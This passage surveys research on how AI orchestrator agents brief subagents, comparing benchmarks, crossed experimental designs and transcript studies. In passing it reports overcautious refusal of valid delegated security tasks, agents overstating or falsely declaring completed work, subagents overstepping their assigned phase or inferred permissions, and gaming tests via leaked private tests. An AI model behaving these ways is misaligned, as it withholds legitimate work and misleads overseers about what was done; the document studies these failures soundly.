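| The correct state of the task | 85.3% |

With the latest part of the transcript as the baseline, the structured record closes 56% of the gap to the full history but only 18% of the gap to the correct state, so how good the message looks depends on which of the two is used as the ceiling.

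The correct state is too generous as a ceiling, though, because it includes conclusions the tasks test for. The ceiling in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* has a similar problem. Its agents play small text games with hidden rules, and each game's designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters stating the rules. gpt-6.1-sol averaged 4.96 marks out of 5 with that note, compared with 4.41 with its whole history from earlier attempts. But the note can include rules the agent never worked out, and we can't blame a writer for leaving those out.

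A fairer ceiling for a brief is a clear list of the relevant items the orchestrator had. In the invoice case, that list would contain the six items from the conversation and nothing about the logo. If the subagent still opens the live database after reading it, the orchestrator's brief can't be the only problem.

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of ceiling. Li and colleagues tested six models, and all six had higher pass rates with the structured record than with the latest part of the transcript, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When a pass also required the correct order status, five of the six did worse with the structured record, by 4 to 10 points. Four of those five differences are within the margin of error, but the structured record no longer had a clear advantage.

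### Changing only the message

Among these experiments, only Stojanovska and colleagues' tests briefs written by an orchestrator. They had four models look up facts about books, Nobel laureates, economic growth and products. In one version, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator that couldn't search had to delegate the questions to subagents that could.

The single agent and the version with delegation both averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the version with delegation 66%. GPT-5 had the largest drop with delegation, from 89% to 35% on recent growth figures. But Qwen3-30B did better with delegation in six of eight comparisons.

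The false descriptions that orchestrators added to their briefs probably explain some of the losses, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the brief, because the orchestrator also stops receiving the search results directly and has to rely on the subagents' reports. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under delegation. Asking the subagents to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures from 35% to 44%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%.

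To isolate the brief's effect, Stojanovska and colleagues could rerun each subagent with the added description deleted. For the novel *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5's brief asked about a film, and the subagent guessed 1913 even though it saw the right book three times in its search results. Another rerun could add the user's original list, which would at least show the subagent the other titles. Deleting every addition would make some briefs worse, though. The brief for the novel *Sebring* named its author, which helped the subagent find the right book.

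Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, vary fewer things at once, though they study one model taking over from another partway through a job. Their "handoff tax" is the quality and money lost in such a switch, not the length-corrected measure above. One model starts fixing a real software issue, and at a set point another takes over. The second model always gets the original task and the edited files, but the amount of the first model's history it gets varies. The table gives the percentage of issues solved, averaged over seven switching points.

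| History passed on | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| None | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The value of more context depends on which model produced it and which model uses it. A stronger model did best without the weaker model's history, but a weaker model did worst without the stronger model's history, scoring about five points lower than with it. Teams that pair a strong orchestrator with cheap subagents are closer to the second case.

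Pass rates understate the effect of the missing history. Without it, the weaker Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with the first model's summary, and the weaker GPT model took twice as many. Reruns of the invoice job should also count steps, which would show any time lost on the failed index.

The two kinds of summary also suggest a way to compare orchestrators. Only the writer changes, while the reader and the history stay the same. Changing the writer made a difference of at most about three points here. Similarly, several orchestrators could each write a brief from the same context, and the same subagent could work from each brief.

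*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* goes further and separates the effects of changing the agent, shortening its history once and shortening it repeatedly. Each game lasts eight lives, and all versions face the same situations in the same order. These are the average marks of gpt-6.1-sol in the last four lives, on the ten games where its notes lost the most:

| What the agent has when a new life begins | Marks out of 5 |
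|---|---|
| Its own complete history | 4.24 |
| The complete record of other agents' lives | 4.29 |
| A 300-character note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| A 300-character note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Giving the record to a new agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record once lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. These figures overstate the usual loss because they come from the ten games with the largest losses. Across all 56 games, notes written from the complete record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

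The single shortening most closely matches an orchestrator's first brief. In this study, changing the writer's instructions made little difference, but access to the complete record helped a lot. Someone testing a three-layer hierarchy could show the lowest orchestrator the user's conversation before it writes its brief, while keeping the brief's length and the subagent's context the same.

### Restoring a single item

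*BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests individual repairs to messages between agents with set roles, such as planners, executors and verifiers. These messages aren't briefs from an orchestrator, but they can fail in the same ways. An agent may omit a fact that the next one needs or send it to the wrong agent, or the right agent may receive it and ignore it. An omission rate based on everything the agents had sent would include only the first of these failures.

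Su and colleagues insert one of these faults into a recorded run and copy the run at that point. One copy continues with the faulty message and the other gets a repair. They use the benchmark's tests to check whether each succeeded. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, adding available information to the message turned failure into success in 12 of 25 cases, while asking the sender for the information did so in only 8 of 52. Neither repair turned a success into a failure, but that could happen only in runs that would have succeeded despite the fault.

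The system they built from these results repairs a message only when similar repairs have helped before. Of the repairs it skipped, 87.5% would not have changed the outcome. On a benchmark where agents must pool information, the selective system raised DeepSeek's success rate from 63.3% to 75.6% (p = 0.027). Repairing every detected gap lowered the rate to 56.7%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

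So a count of omissions probably includes many that do no harm, and reruns can identify the ones that do. But reruns can miss an omission that matters only under rare conditions. If one rewrite in fifty changes the rounding, there is a 67% chance that none of twenty reruns of the invoice job will need the accountant's approval.

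## What multi-agent benchmarks score

A rerun shows how much one brief helped one subagent. To choose between orchestrators, we need to compare them over many tasks, and six benchmarks do that. Four run real subagents: *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026). *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the subagents with a simulation. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) grades the orchestrator's briefs without running any subagents.

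| Benchmark | Same for every orchestrator | What earns points | Does the text of the brief count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmBench | Tasks, harness, a pool of six subagent models | Task results; a judge's marks for three skills | As part of one mark |
| MS-Eval | Tasks, harness, subagent types | Delegating at the right time; matching a reference plan; gains over a single agent | Only to identify the kind of subtask |
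| DecisionBench | Tasks, a pool of 11 models | Task results, cost, choice of model | No |
| ClawArena-Team | Tasks, the subagents' models | Task results, permissions, choice of model type | No |
| OrchBench | The division into subtasks, the simulator | Simulated quality, time and tokens | No, because the plans contain no briefs |
| PerspectiveGap | Roles, a list of facts | Giving each role exactly the facts it needs | Yes |

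### Marks for delegation as a whole

SwarmBench has 50 examples of each of eight kinds of task, including maths problems, file downloads, web searches and a treasure hunt on a hidden map. The orchestrator has to work through subagents because it isn't allowed to use tools and the harness hides part of the task from it. It writes a role and a task for each subagent, and chooses the subagent's tools and model.

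Apart from scoring the results, Gao, Jin and colleagues have an LLM judge read the record of the orchestrator's actions. The judge gives separate marks out of 100 for decomposition, delegation and aggregation, and has instructions to ignore whether the final answer was right. For a high delegation mark, the rubric asks for:

- a specific and necessary role for each subagent, without overlaps
- a description of what the subagent should discover, verify or synthesise
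- a model that suits the role, chosen with the descriptions of the available models in mind
- a concrete, bounded and actionable task
- a number of subagents that the structure of the task justifies

A mark of 90 or more means excellent delegation, 70 to 89 means minor issues, and 40 to 69 means notable weaknesses. Only the criteria about roles and tasks concern the brief. An orchestrator loses marks for either writing a vague brief or choosing an unsuitable model, so the mark alone doesn't show which mistake it made.

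The invoice brief would score rather well. It is concrete, bounded and actionable because it names one query to rewrite, a target time and a deliverable. The rubric doesn't require the judge to compare the brief with what the orchestrator knew, so the missing test database lowers the score only if the judge happens to consider it.

To check the judge, a human annotator scored 50 runs of each task. For delegation, the judge's and annotator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.770 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.684, which Gao, Jin and colleagues call relatively strong agreement. A straight-line fit to the judge's scores would account for about 59% of the variation in the annotator's (0.770 squared). Correlation doesn't detect constant bias, so a judge that scored every run 20 points too high would get the same result. More importantly for briefs, the annotator scored the same broad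 skill as the judge, so the two could agree while both overlooked a missing constraint.

GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator on six of the eight tasks and averaged 50.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. Some of that lead may come from choosing subagents well. In a follow-up on four tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs. Removing the notes on how well each subagent model performed lowered the average by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the notes on workflows and 1.8 for the practical tips.

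### When to delegate, and to whom

Ding and colleagues built MS-Eval around reference plans for 166 office and research tasks. For 77 tasks, the plan is for the orchestrator to work alone. For the other 89, the plan lists which subagents to start and when. The under-delegation rate is the share of those 89 tasks in which the orchestrator starts no subagents, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 in which it starts at least one.

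For a finer comparison, a model labels every subagent by the kind of work it received, using 24 labels, and a program pairs the actual subagents with those in the plan. Precision is the share of actual subagents with a partner in the plan, and recall is the share of planned ones with a partner in the run. (Subagents that do the same subtask count as one.)

| Orchestrator | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Precision | Recall |
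|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 29.6% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 46.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 52.7% | 25.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 29.4% | 10.5% |

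GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't call for it. Kimi K3 delegated much less, and was the only model to beat its own single-agent version on success, steps and cost together. These results show large differences in behaviour that affect token costs, but they don't measure the quality of the brief. If the reference plan for the invoice job were one subagent that edits a database query, an orchestrator would get full credit for starting that subagent, whatever the brief left out.

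Ding and colleagues also put the reference plan into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised both precision and recall to about 90% or more. On the tasks it delegated, the model then succeeded about as often as a single agent. When it succeeded, it took 13% fewer steps at about 3.2 times the cost, judging by the published ratios. The experiment doesn't show why the model succeeded no more often than a single agent despite having the plan. The briefs or the subagents may have been poor, or the single agent may already have solved everything this model can solve.

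DecisionBench tests whether an orchestrator picks the right model for a subtask. The orchestrator can choose from 11 models, and the chosen model receives only its own system prompt and the text the orchestrator writes. The benchmark scores routing fidelity, which is the share of delegations that go to the model with the best record on the skill in question. It doesn't score the orchestrator's text, though the setup would be good for studying briefs.

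Gao, Wang and colleagues varied what the orchestrators could find out about the other models. Over 23,375 task instances, the quality of the results changed little even when fidelity changed a lot. The last column shows accuracy on GAIA, a set of general questions that require tools. Delegation was most common on GAIA.

| Information about the other models | Delegations scored | Sent to the best model | GAIA accuracy |
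|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7% |
| Published claims and rankings, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Statistics from earlier runs, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3% |
| Two judges' summaries, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3% |
| Statistics from earlier runs, on request | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8% |

Across all three task sets, no condition differed significantly in quality from the one with names only (p ≥ 0.21). Gao, Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that scored only quality would have missed the differences in orchestration. They are right, but a simpler explanation for the flat results, which they partly give, is that the orchestrators seldom delegated, averaging between zero and 0.41 delegations per task depending on the task set and condition. The orchestrators with the best fidelity also made fewer well-chosen delegations in total, 36 of 122 (29.5%),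 compared with 48 of 339 (14.2%) where orchestrators delegated more. Better briefs would likewise have had little effect on average quality, since most tasks involved no brief.

They also estimate that perfect delegation would raise results by 15 to 31 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the best model receives the whole task, loses nothing in the handoff, and succeeds as often as it did on similar tasks of its own. An orchestrator that wrote poor briefs would therefore fall short of the estimate even if it always chose the best model.

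OrchBench comes closer to scoring what messages contain, although the planner writes no messages. The planner receives a job already divided into subtasks and a list of the subtasks that need results from others. It assigns the subtasks to agents and sets the fraction of each result to keep when it passes between agents. A program then calculates the consequences, halving the quality of any input whose transfer the planner omitted. In jobs with 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted 0.07 transfers on average and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini omitted 22.7.

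Counting forgotten transfers is a sensible way to score omissions at scale. Ren and colleagues find that the share of transfers a planner remembers predicts quality better than the number of agents does, though this is partly built into their simulator, which penalises forgotten transfers. Six models' simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of the work in real Claude Code runs, but leaving out one of the six lowers the correlation to 0.421. The correlation for forgotten transfers was 0.664 and not statistically significant (p = 0.157).

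Even a perfect simulator of this kind would miss the faults in the invoice brief, because "Keep 60%" doesn't specify which parts of a conversation to keep. Two summaries could each keep 60%, one including the test-database rule and the other the new logo.

### Grading the text itself

PerspectiveGap has 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and a shuffled list of seven to 13 pieces of information. One item on every list is a decoy, such as advice on formatting prompts, that is useful to the orchestrator but to none of the subagents. The orchestrator has to give each role only the information it needs, once by listing item numbers and once by writing the actual prompts. It writes these prompts before any work starts, mostly for roles that repeat in a loop, so they resemble standing instructions more than a request for one job.

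A program scores the prompts against an answer key. For each item, it collects the words and short phrases that distinguish it from the scenario's other items. A prompt counts as containing an item if at least 70% of these appear, and an item that the role shouldn't have must stay below 30%. To pass, the orchestrator must get every item right for every role. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average over the two formats, and GPT-5.5 was far ahead with 62.0%.

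The strict pass rate does not show what went wrong. The table below gives error rates for six models' written prompts, calculated from the published coverage and precision.

| Orchestrator | Scenarios passed | Needed items left out | Included items the role didn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
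| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.4% | 42.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.4 left out the smallest share of needed items of all 33 models but passed almost no scenarios, because a single unneeded item fails the whole scenario and the role didn't need about one in six of the items it included. Sonnet 5 passed more scenarios than Opus 4.8, though it left out needed items seven times as often. Pass rate is therefore the wrong basis for choosing between those two models if the concern is missing constraints.

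Sonnet 5's figure also needs checking. When the model only had to list item numbers, it left out 5.6%, so it could usually identify who needed what. It may have dropped items while writing, or paraphrased them so freely that the program didn't detect them. Sun and colleagues warn that the program can penalise good paraphrases. Its results matched those of human annotators on 99.4% of 716 sampled judgements, so this is unlikely to be a general problem, but it could still affect one model.

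The program also has the opposite weakness. Like any search for words, it would accept "Any change to rounding needs the accountant's approval, if there's time" as the original rule.

In the item-number format, models failed to give the shared background to 17% to 45% of the reviewer roles that needed it, depending on how the team was organised. Perhaps they left it out because it belonged to several roles and wasn't obviously about any one of them. Unnecessary items can do more harm than the logo did. If the orchestrator gives a coder the private tests meant for the reviewer, the coder can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem.

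Three weaker models did no better when Sun and colleagues had them list what each subagent needed, and why, before writing the prompts. One model's pass rate stayed at 2.7%, and the other two models' rates fell from 1.8% to zero.

PerspectiveGap is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of briefing, but its task is easier than briefing in a real session. The orchestrator starts with a short list in which every item but one is useful to at least one role. In a real session, the user's remark about the test database might be twenty messages back, between two unrelated remarks. Five of the benchmark's creators decided what each role needs, and no outside annotators have checked their decisions. No subagent receives the prompts, so we also don't know which errors would have spoiled the work.

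### Why final success is a poor measure of a brief

Scoring the subagents' completed work measures the combined effect of the brief and the subagent that read it. In *Partial Routing* (2026), for instance, every brief states the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the acceptance criteria, and the evaluator scores only the completed task.

Strong subagents make up for bad briefs, as they did in Xu and colleagues' study until they were replaced with cheaper ones. Weak subagents can fail even with a good brief. For example, a complete list of constraints won't help a model that can't write a fast query.

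Retries make the effect of an incomplete brief harder to see in final success rates. Suppose a subagent succeeds 40% of the time with an incomplete brief and 70% with a complete one. If the orchestrator can recognise a failure and try again, and the attempts are independent, three attempts raise these figures to 78% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 19, and with five attempts it is under 8. The extra attempts add cost, which many leaderboards report separately or not at all. Retrying also doesn't undo the side effects of earlier attempts, such as changes a subagent made to customer records while experimenting.

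An orchestrator can succeed without briefing any subagents. Ding and colleagues compared each model's runs with and without the option of delegating, and found 625 cases in which the option helped. In 305 of them, the main agent did all the work itself, so good briefs can't explain those gains.

ClawArena-Team addresses part of the problem by giving every orchestrator the same subagents, which run on two fairly small Gemma models. The orchestrator can read only text and open only some of the folders, so it has to delegate. Its score is the share of questions answered correctly, multiplied by the average of four measures of management: whether subagents used the tools they were given, whether they opened the files they were given, whether read-only subagents lacked tools for making changes, and whether images and audio went to a model that can process them. Claude Fable 5 came first, with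 74.4% of questions correct and an overall score of 60.0%.

With the subagents fixed, a difference in correct answers must come from the orchestrator or from chance. If it comes from the orchestrator, the cause could be its planning, its briefs or how it combined the reports. The ranking also holds only for these subagents. Xiong and colleagues note that stronger subagents might make up for an orchestrator's carelessness, and that weaker ones might force even a careful orchestrator to grant too many permissions.

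### Crossing orchestrators with subagents

To separate the contribution of the brief from that of its reader, we can have several orchestrators each brief several fixed subagents:

1. The harness saves what an orchestrator could read at the moment of delegation, for 100 subtasks. The division of the work is already settled, so every orchestrator has to brief the same subtask.
2. Each orchestrator writes one brief per subtask.
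3. Every subagent works from every brief in a fresh copy of the files, without questions or retries.
4. A program checks the work against the answer key.

The harness has to be the same throughout. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness around one model moved its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a fixed harness moved the score by 5.1 to 6.0 points.

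Here are invented results for three orchestrators and three subagents, as percentages of subtasks done correctly:

| | Weak subagent | Medium subagent | Strong subagent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator A | 52 | 70 | 82 | 68 |
| Orchestrator B | 40 | 62 | 81 | 61 |
| Orchestrator C | 22 | 51 | 80 | 51 |
| Average | 38 | 61 | 81 | 60 |

If a benchmark had tested only A with the weak subagent and C with the strong one, C would have won by 28 points, although A scores at least as high as C in every column. This can easily happen when each company's orchestrator is tested with that company's own subagents.

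We can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + orchestrator effect + subagent effect + interaction

A's orchestrator effect is 68 − 60 = +8, and C's is −9. The weak subagent's effect is 38 − 60 = −22. Without an interaction, C with the weak subagent would score 60 − 9 − 22 = 29. The actual score is 22, so the interaction is −7. With the strong subagent, C's expected score is 72 and its actual score is 80, so the interaction is +8. C's briefs therefore lower scores most with the weak subagent, which is least able to make up for their flaws.

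Squaring the effects and summing them over the nine cells attributes 81% of the variation to the subagents, 13% to the orchestrators and 6% to the interaction. So an outcome score in this example would mostly measure the subagents, even though the briefs make a 30-point difference to the weak subagent.

*DeltaScience* reports an analysis of the same form, with tasks and AI systems in place of orchestrators and subagents. Tasks accounted for 52.3% of the variation and systems for 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% combines interaction with noise, which can't be separated when the table has only one average per cell. A crossed study of briefs needs repeated runs in every cell to separate them.

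Detecting these differences also takes many runs. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 7-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it is at the edge of statistical significance. The 2-point difference between A and C with the strong subagent would be too small to detect. Weak subagents are therefore better for measuring brief quality, provided they can do the task when given a good brief. Adding a fourth row that uses a brief written from the answer key would show whether they can.

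The gap in the strong column may be small because the strong subagent finds what C left out, or because the remaining tasks are too hard for it whatever the brief contains. The subagent's tool calls would help show which explanation is right, because recovering a missing fact usually requires opening the file that holds it.

The experimenter also has to choose whether to tell the orchestrators which subagent will read each brief. If each orchestrator writes one brief for all three subagents, the design compares the briefs themselves. If it knows the reader and writes a version for each subagent, the design also measures whether it explains more to a weaker one. An orchestrator that does this well could score higher with the weak subagent without writing better briefs for the others.

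## What transcripts of real runs show

A transcript records what each agent in a run read, wrote and did, so it can show mistakes that benchmark designers didn't think to test for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes a run in which a coordinator asked a legal specialist about a customer's discount. The specialist's record showed that the discount was approved on conditions, including a renewal cap of 7%. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent that managed the customer database, and the final entry failed the check for those terms.

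That transcript shows that the coordinator had the conditions and didn't send them on, but it can't show how often coordinators do this. Shekkizhar and colleagues collected more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, but they claim only that certain kinds of failure occur, not how frequent they are. One of their 20 kinds, scope distortion, covers delegations that drop, narrow or broaden a constraint such as a price ceiling. The agents in these runs often work for different companies and can write back, so many of the messages are requests between peers rather than briefs.

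### Sorting failures into kinds

Many later studies start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Six experts analysed runs of seven multi-agent systems on over 200 tasks and refined its failure definitions until annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.88). The team also built an LLM judge to apply the definitions to more runs, and the collection now contains over 1,600 runs.

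MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, communication between agents, and checking of the work. Two modes cover agents that disobey their task or role instructions. Information withholding and failing to ask for clarification come closest to an incomplete brief, but withholding covers messages in every direction, including a subagent's report that leaves out the timings. The invoice subagent that experiments on the live database is also hard to classify, because it disobeys the user's rule while following its brief.

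The original percentages are out of date, since most of the runs used models such as GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues later applied MAST to newer models on ITBench, where agents diagnose computer outages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes per run and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. The main problems were that agents wrongly declared success or didn't know when to stop, and neither is a measure of how well an agent was briefed.

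Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, labelled individual messages between agents in 824 logs, with high agreement (κ = 0.84). Of the four kinds of error, missing information, such as a unit or a condition, made up 29.1%. This is a share of errors, so the share of messages that omit something depends on how many messages contain errors. It would be about 3% if one message in ten contained an error, and about 15% if half did. The logs also include many messages that aren't briefs.

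Agreement can be lower when other people use the categories. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and had three annotators choose the main one for each of 536 failed runs. Their agreement was κ = 0.62, although they had practised together first. A fourth annotator, who reviewed everything, settled on a different set of categories from the three annotators' combined labels in 21% of runs.

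### One failure, several possible causes

If the invoice subagent slows down the live database for every customer, one reader of the transcript might blame the orchestrator for omitting the rule, another the subagent for not checking which database it was using, and a third the harness for giving the subagent access. Each would have a point. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the steps that caused failure in 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Researchers studying briefs can avoid much of this disagreement by checking only whether the orchestrator had the rule and whether the brief contains it.

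Changing the brief and rerunning the job doesn't establish what caused a failure either, because identical runs can end differently. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks unchanged from the beginning, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Replaying the recorded run up to a chosen step raised this to 81%. A single repair at a suspicious step then fixed 20% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task fixed 7% in up to three attempts.

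People who read only failed runs can also overestimate how much harm errors do. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, analysed 1,828 runs, over half of them from the MAST collection. An LLM judge found at least one local error in 75% of the failed runs and 54% of the successful ones.

To test whether such errors mattered, Huang and colleagues resumed runs from the point of the error, with and without a correction. On one set of exam questions, 42% of failed runs succeeded when resumed with the correction and 1% without it. On a set of maths problems, however, 49% succeeded with the correction and 42% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and many of the agents ran on a much smaller model, so some corrections may have helped in ways other than fixing the error. Having Gemini rewrite steps that contained no errors would be a useful control.

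### What subagents need to know about one another

Anthropic found that short briefs were causing problems, including the duplicated semiconductor searches, by watching agents work. According to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, Anthropic's engineers ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools and followed the agents step by step. They could see what went wrong, but they chose which example to publish and didn't say how many runs had the problem. Anthropic reports that rewriting tool descriptions cut completion times by 40%, but gives no such figure for rewriting briefs.

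*SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes another research system, reports a similar problem, also without saying how often it occurred. Subagents given only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent had already confirmed.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a different problem, which an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks had in a single Claude Code session. Four subagents were working on the same code when one ran a command that temporarily sets aside unsaved changes across the whole project. Nothing broke, but the command could have disrupted the others' work. The command is reasonable when only one agent is running, so the subagents needed to avoid it only because the orchestrator had started several at once.

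That restriction doesn't appear in the user's conversation. The same is true of the semiconductor case, where each subagent needed to know what the others were covering. The list of relevant items for a brief therefore has to draw on the orchestrator's plan as well as the user's messages. In the invoice case, a second subagent running heavy queries on the test database would distort the first one's timings, so the first subagent's brief should mention those queries.

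Garg also found that skills active in the main session didn't reach the subagents, and now has the orchestrator point each subagent to the skill files it needs. Much of the account comes from asking the orchestrator to critique its own delegation. Garg warns that the orchestrator identified the most harmful mistake by its own assessment, not by measurement.

### GitHub's test of delegating less

GitHub used language models to review full transcripts of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant, and found that the main agent sometimes delegated tasks that were already narrow or fully described in the handoff. The subagent then searched the project again for information the main agent already had. Such a brief would get full marks for completeness, although the main agent should have done the work itself.

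In 2026 GitHub changed the system to delegate more selectively. It also advised that a handoff should cover the user's request, what is already known, what the subagent is responsible for and what it should return. In a live-traffic test of the old and new versions, tool failures per session fell by 23%, and waiting time fell by 5% for sessions near the slowest end. GitHub reports no loss of quality, but gives no quality scores, sample sizes or margins of error.

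The comparison is better evidence of cause than a collection of failed runs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of better briefs. Failed searches by subagents fell by 15%, while the time subagents' models spent working per user fell by 12%. If those figures are comparable, failures per unit of subagent work fell by only about 3% (0.85 ÷ 0.88 = 0.97). Most of the drop in failed searches probably came from using subagents less.

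### Briefs that say too much

Kolev's complaint about Cursor reproduces much of the brief that prompted it. The user had asked a subagent to "open PRs for all of these changes" (pull requests, which propose changes to shared code). The orchestrator turned this into a long brief with a list of changed files, a guess at the branch name, old task lists, detailed steps and a template for the pull request descriptions. The subagent already had the team's own instructions for writing those descriptions.

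Kolev wanted the user's sentence passed on with little or no addition. But Cursor's subagents start without the conversation, so they would have needed an explanation of "these changes". The list of changed files was useful for that, if accurate, but the old task lists and the template were not. The Cursor employee who replied wondered whether the model, Composer 2.5, was at fault, because it sometimes ignored direct requests, and asked if other models did the same. Kolev replied but didn't report trying any.

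The orchestrator also told the subagent that "commits and pushes are authorized". This was a reasonable inference, since opening a pull request normally requires both, but the user never said so explicitly. The subagent had no way to tell the orchestrator's inference from the user's instructions. A brief can overstate permissions as well as weaken constraints, and checking only whether the brief preserves the user's rules won't detect overstated permissions.

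Too much detail in a brief can also make the subagent's report look like independent confirmation. In legal scenarios run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, lead agents sometimes described their own documents to a specialist and asked for an analysis. Some specialists replied that they didn't have the documents. Others didn't mention this and answered from the lead's description, so the lead could get its own assumptions back as if someone had checked them.

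In another Cursor forum thread, *Web triggered agents spawning incorrect subagents*, Cursor examined runs that seemed to be starting the wrong subagents. It found that the right ones had started but had done more than their part of the job. For example, a subagent meant only to check eligibility began implementing the whole plan, which it could read on disk. Cursor blamed Composer 2.5 for not following its instructions. To rule out a bad brief, we would also need to know whether the orchestrator had told the subagent to stop after its own phase.

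### Refusals in the Quesma experiment

A 2026 experiment by the software company Quesma tested a team of Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. Fable 5 wrote the briefs and Opus 5 did most of the work, while cheaper models explored and reviewed. The team solved 78% of the tasks, but it failed all 15 attempts at three security tasks, including recovering a password, because a safety classifier blocked the requests to Opus 5. When Opus 5 was given the same tasks directly, it succeeded in all six attempts. This seems at first to show that a badly worded brief can make a model refuse valid work.

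That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the older Opus 4.8 behaved the same way when a subtask was delegated to it. However, the direct and delegated runs differed in more than the wording of the request. The delegated model also had a system prompt that cast it as an "executor", and it received its task from another model. Quesma suspects that the subtask lost its original context and was reduced to "find the secret", but it quotes none of the briefs and acknowledges that the mechanism is unproven.

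Two further runs would test whether the brief's wording caused the refusals. One would give the executor the original task word for word, and the other would give the orchestrator's brief to Opus 5 directly. If Opus 5 refused the brief and the executor did not refuse the original task, the wording would be the likely cause.

Quesma also found that attempts with three to five handoffs succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 50% for those with six or more, and recommends limiting the number of handoffs. But an orchestrator may delegate again because the work is already going badly, so the extra handoffs could be a result of the problems rather than their cause. Comparing runs of the same task with and without a limit would better test whether a limit helps.

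### Getting a rate from transcripts

To calculate a rate, researchers must choose which briefs to read before they know which ones went wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues did this by taking the first brief for every book in their test. In up to 98% of the briefs for older books, GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was. For newer books, only 6% of the details of this kind that it added to briefs were right, compared with 63% of those it added to its own first searches. GPT-5 may guess less carefully when writing for a subagent, but it didn't add the detail every time, so the two percentages may cover different books.

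Some models rarely delegate, so transcripts from ordinary use may contain few of their briefs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of documents and could choose whether to use subagents. GLM-5.3 used them in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Opus 5 in none. A sample of these runs would therefore contain no Opus 5 briefs to score.

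Results are also harder to compare when models choose whether to delegate. Among incomplete reviews in that study, agents explicitly overstated what they had done in 56% of the runs with subagents and 74% of those without. According to the paper, this doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, and the models that chose to delegate may have been more honest. Requiring every orchestrator to brief the same subtask avoids both problems, but Opus 5 would then have to write briefs it might never write in ordinary use.

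## How people brief one another

A transcript shows what an orchestrator wrote, but not what it expected the subagent to understand. Researchers who study people can ask the sender what they meant to convey and separately ask the receiver what they understood. Much of this work comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at each change of shift. A handover resembles a note to a successor more than a brief, because the incoming doctor takes over all of the patients' care. It is also partly spoken, so the incoming doctor can ask questions.

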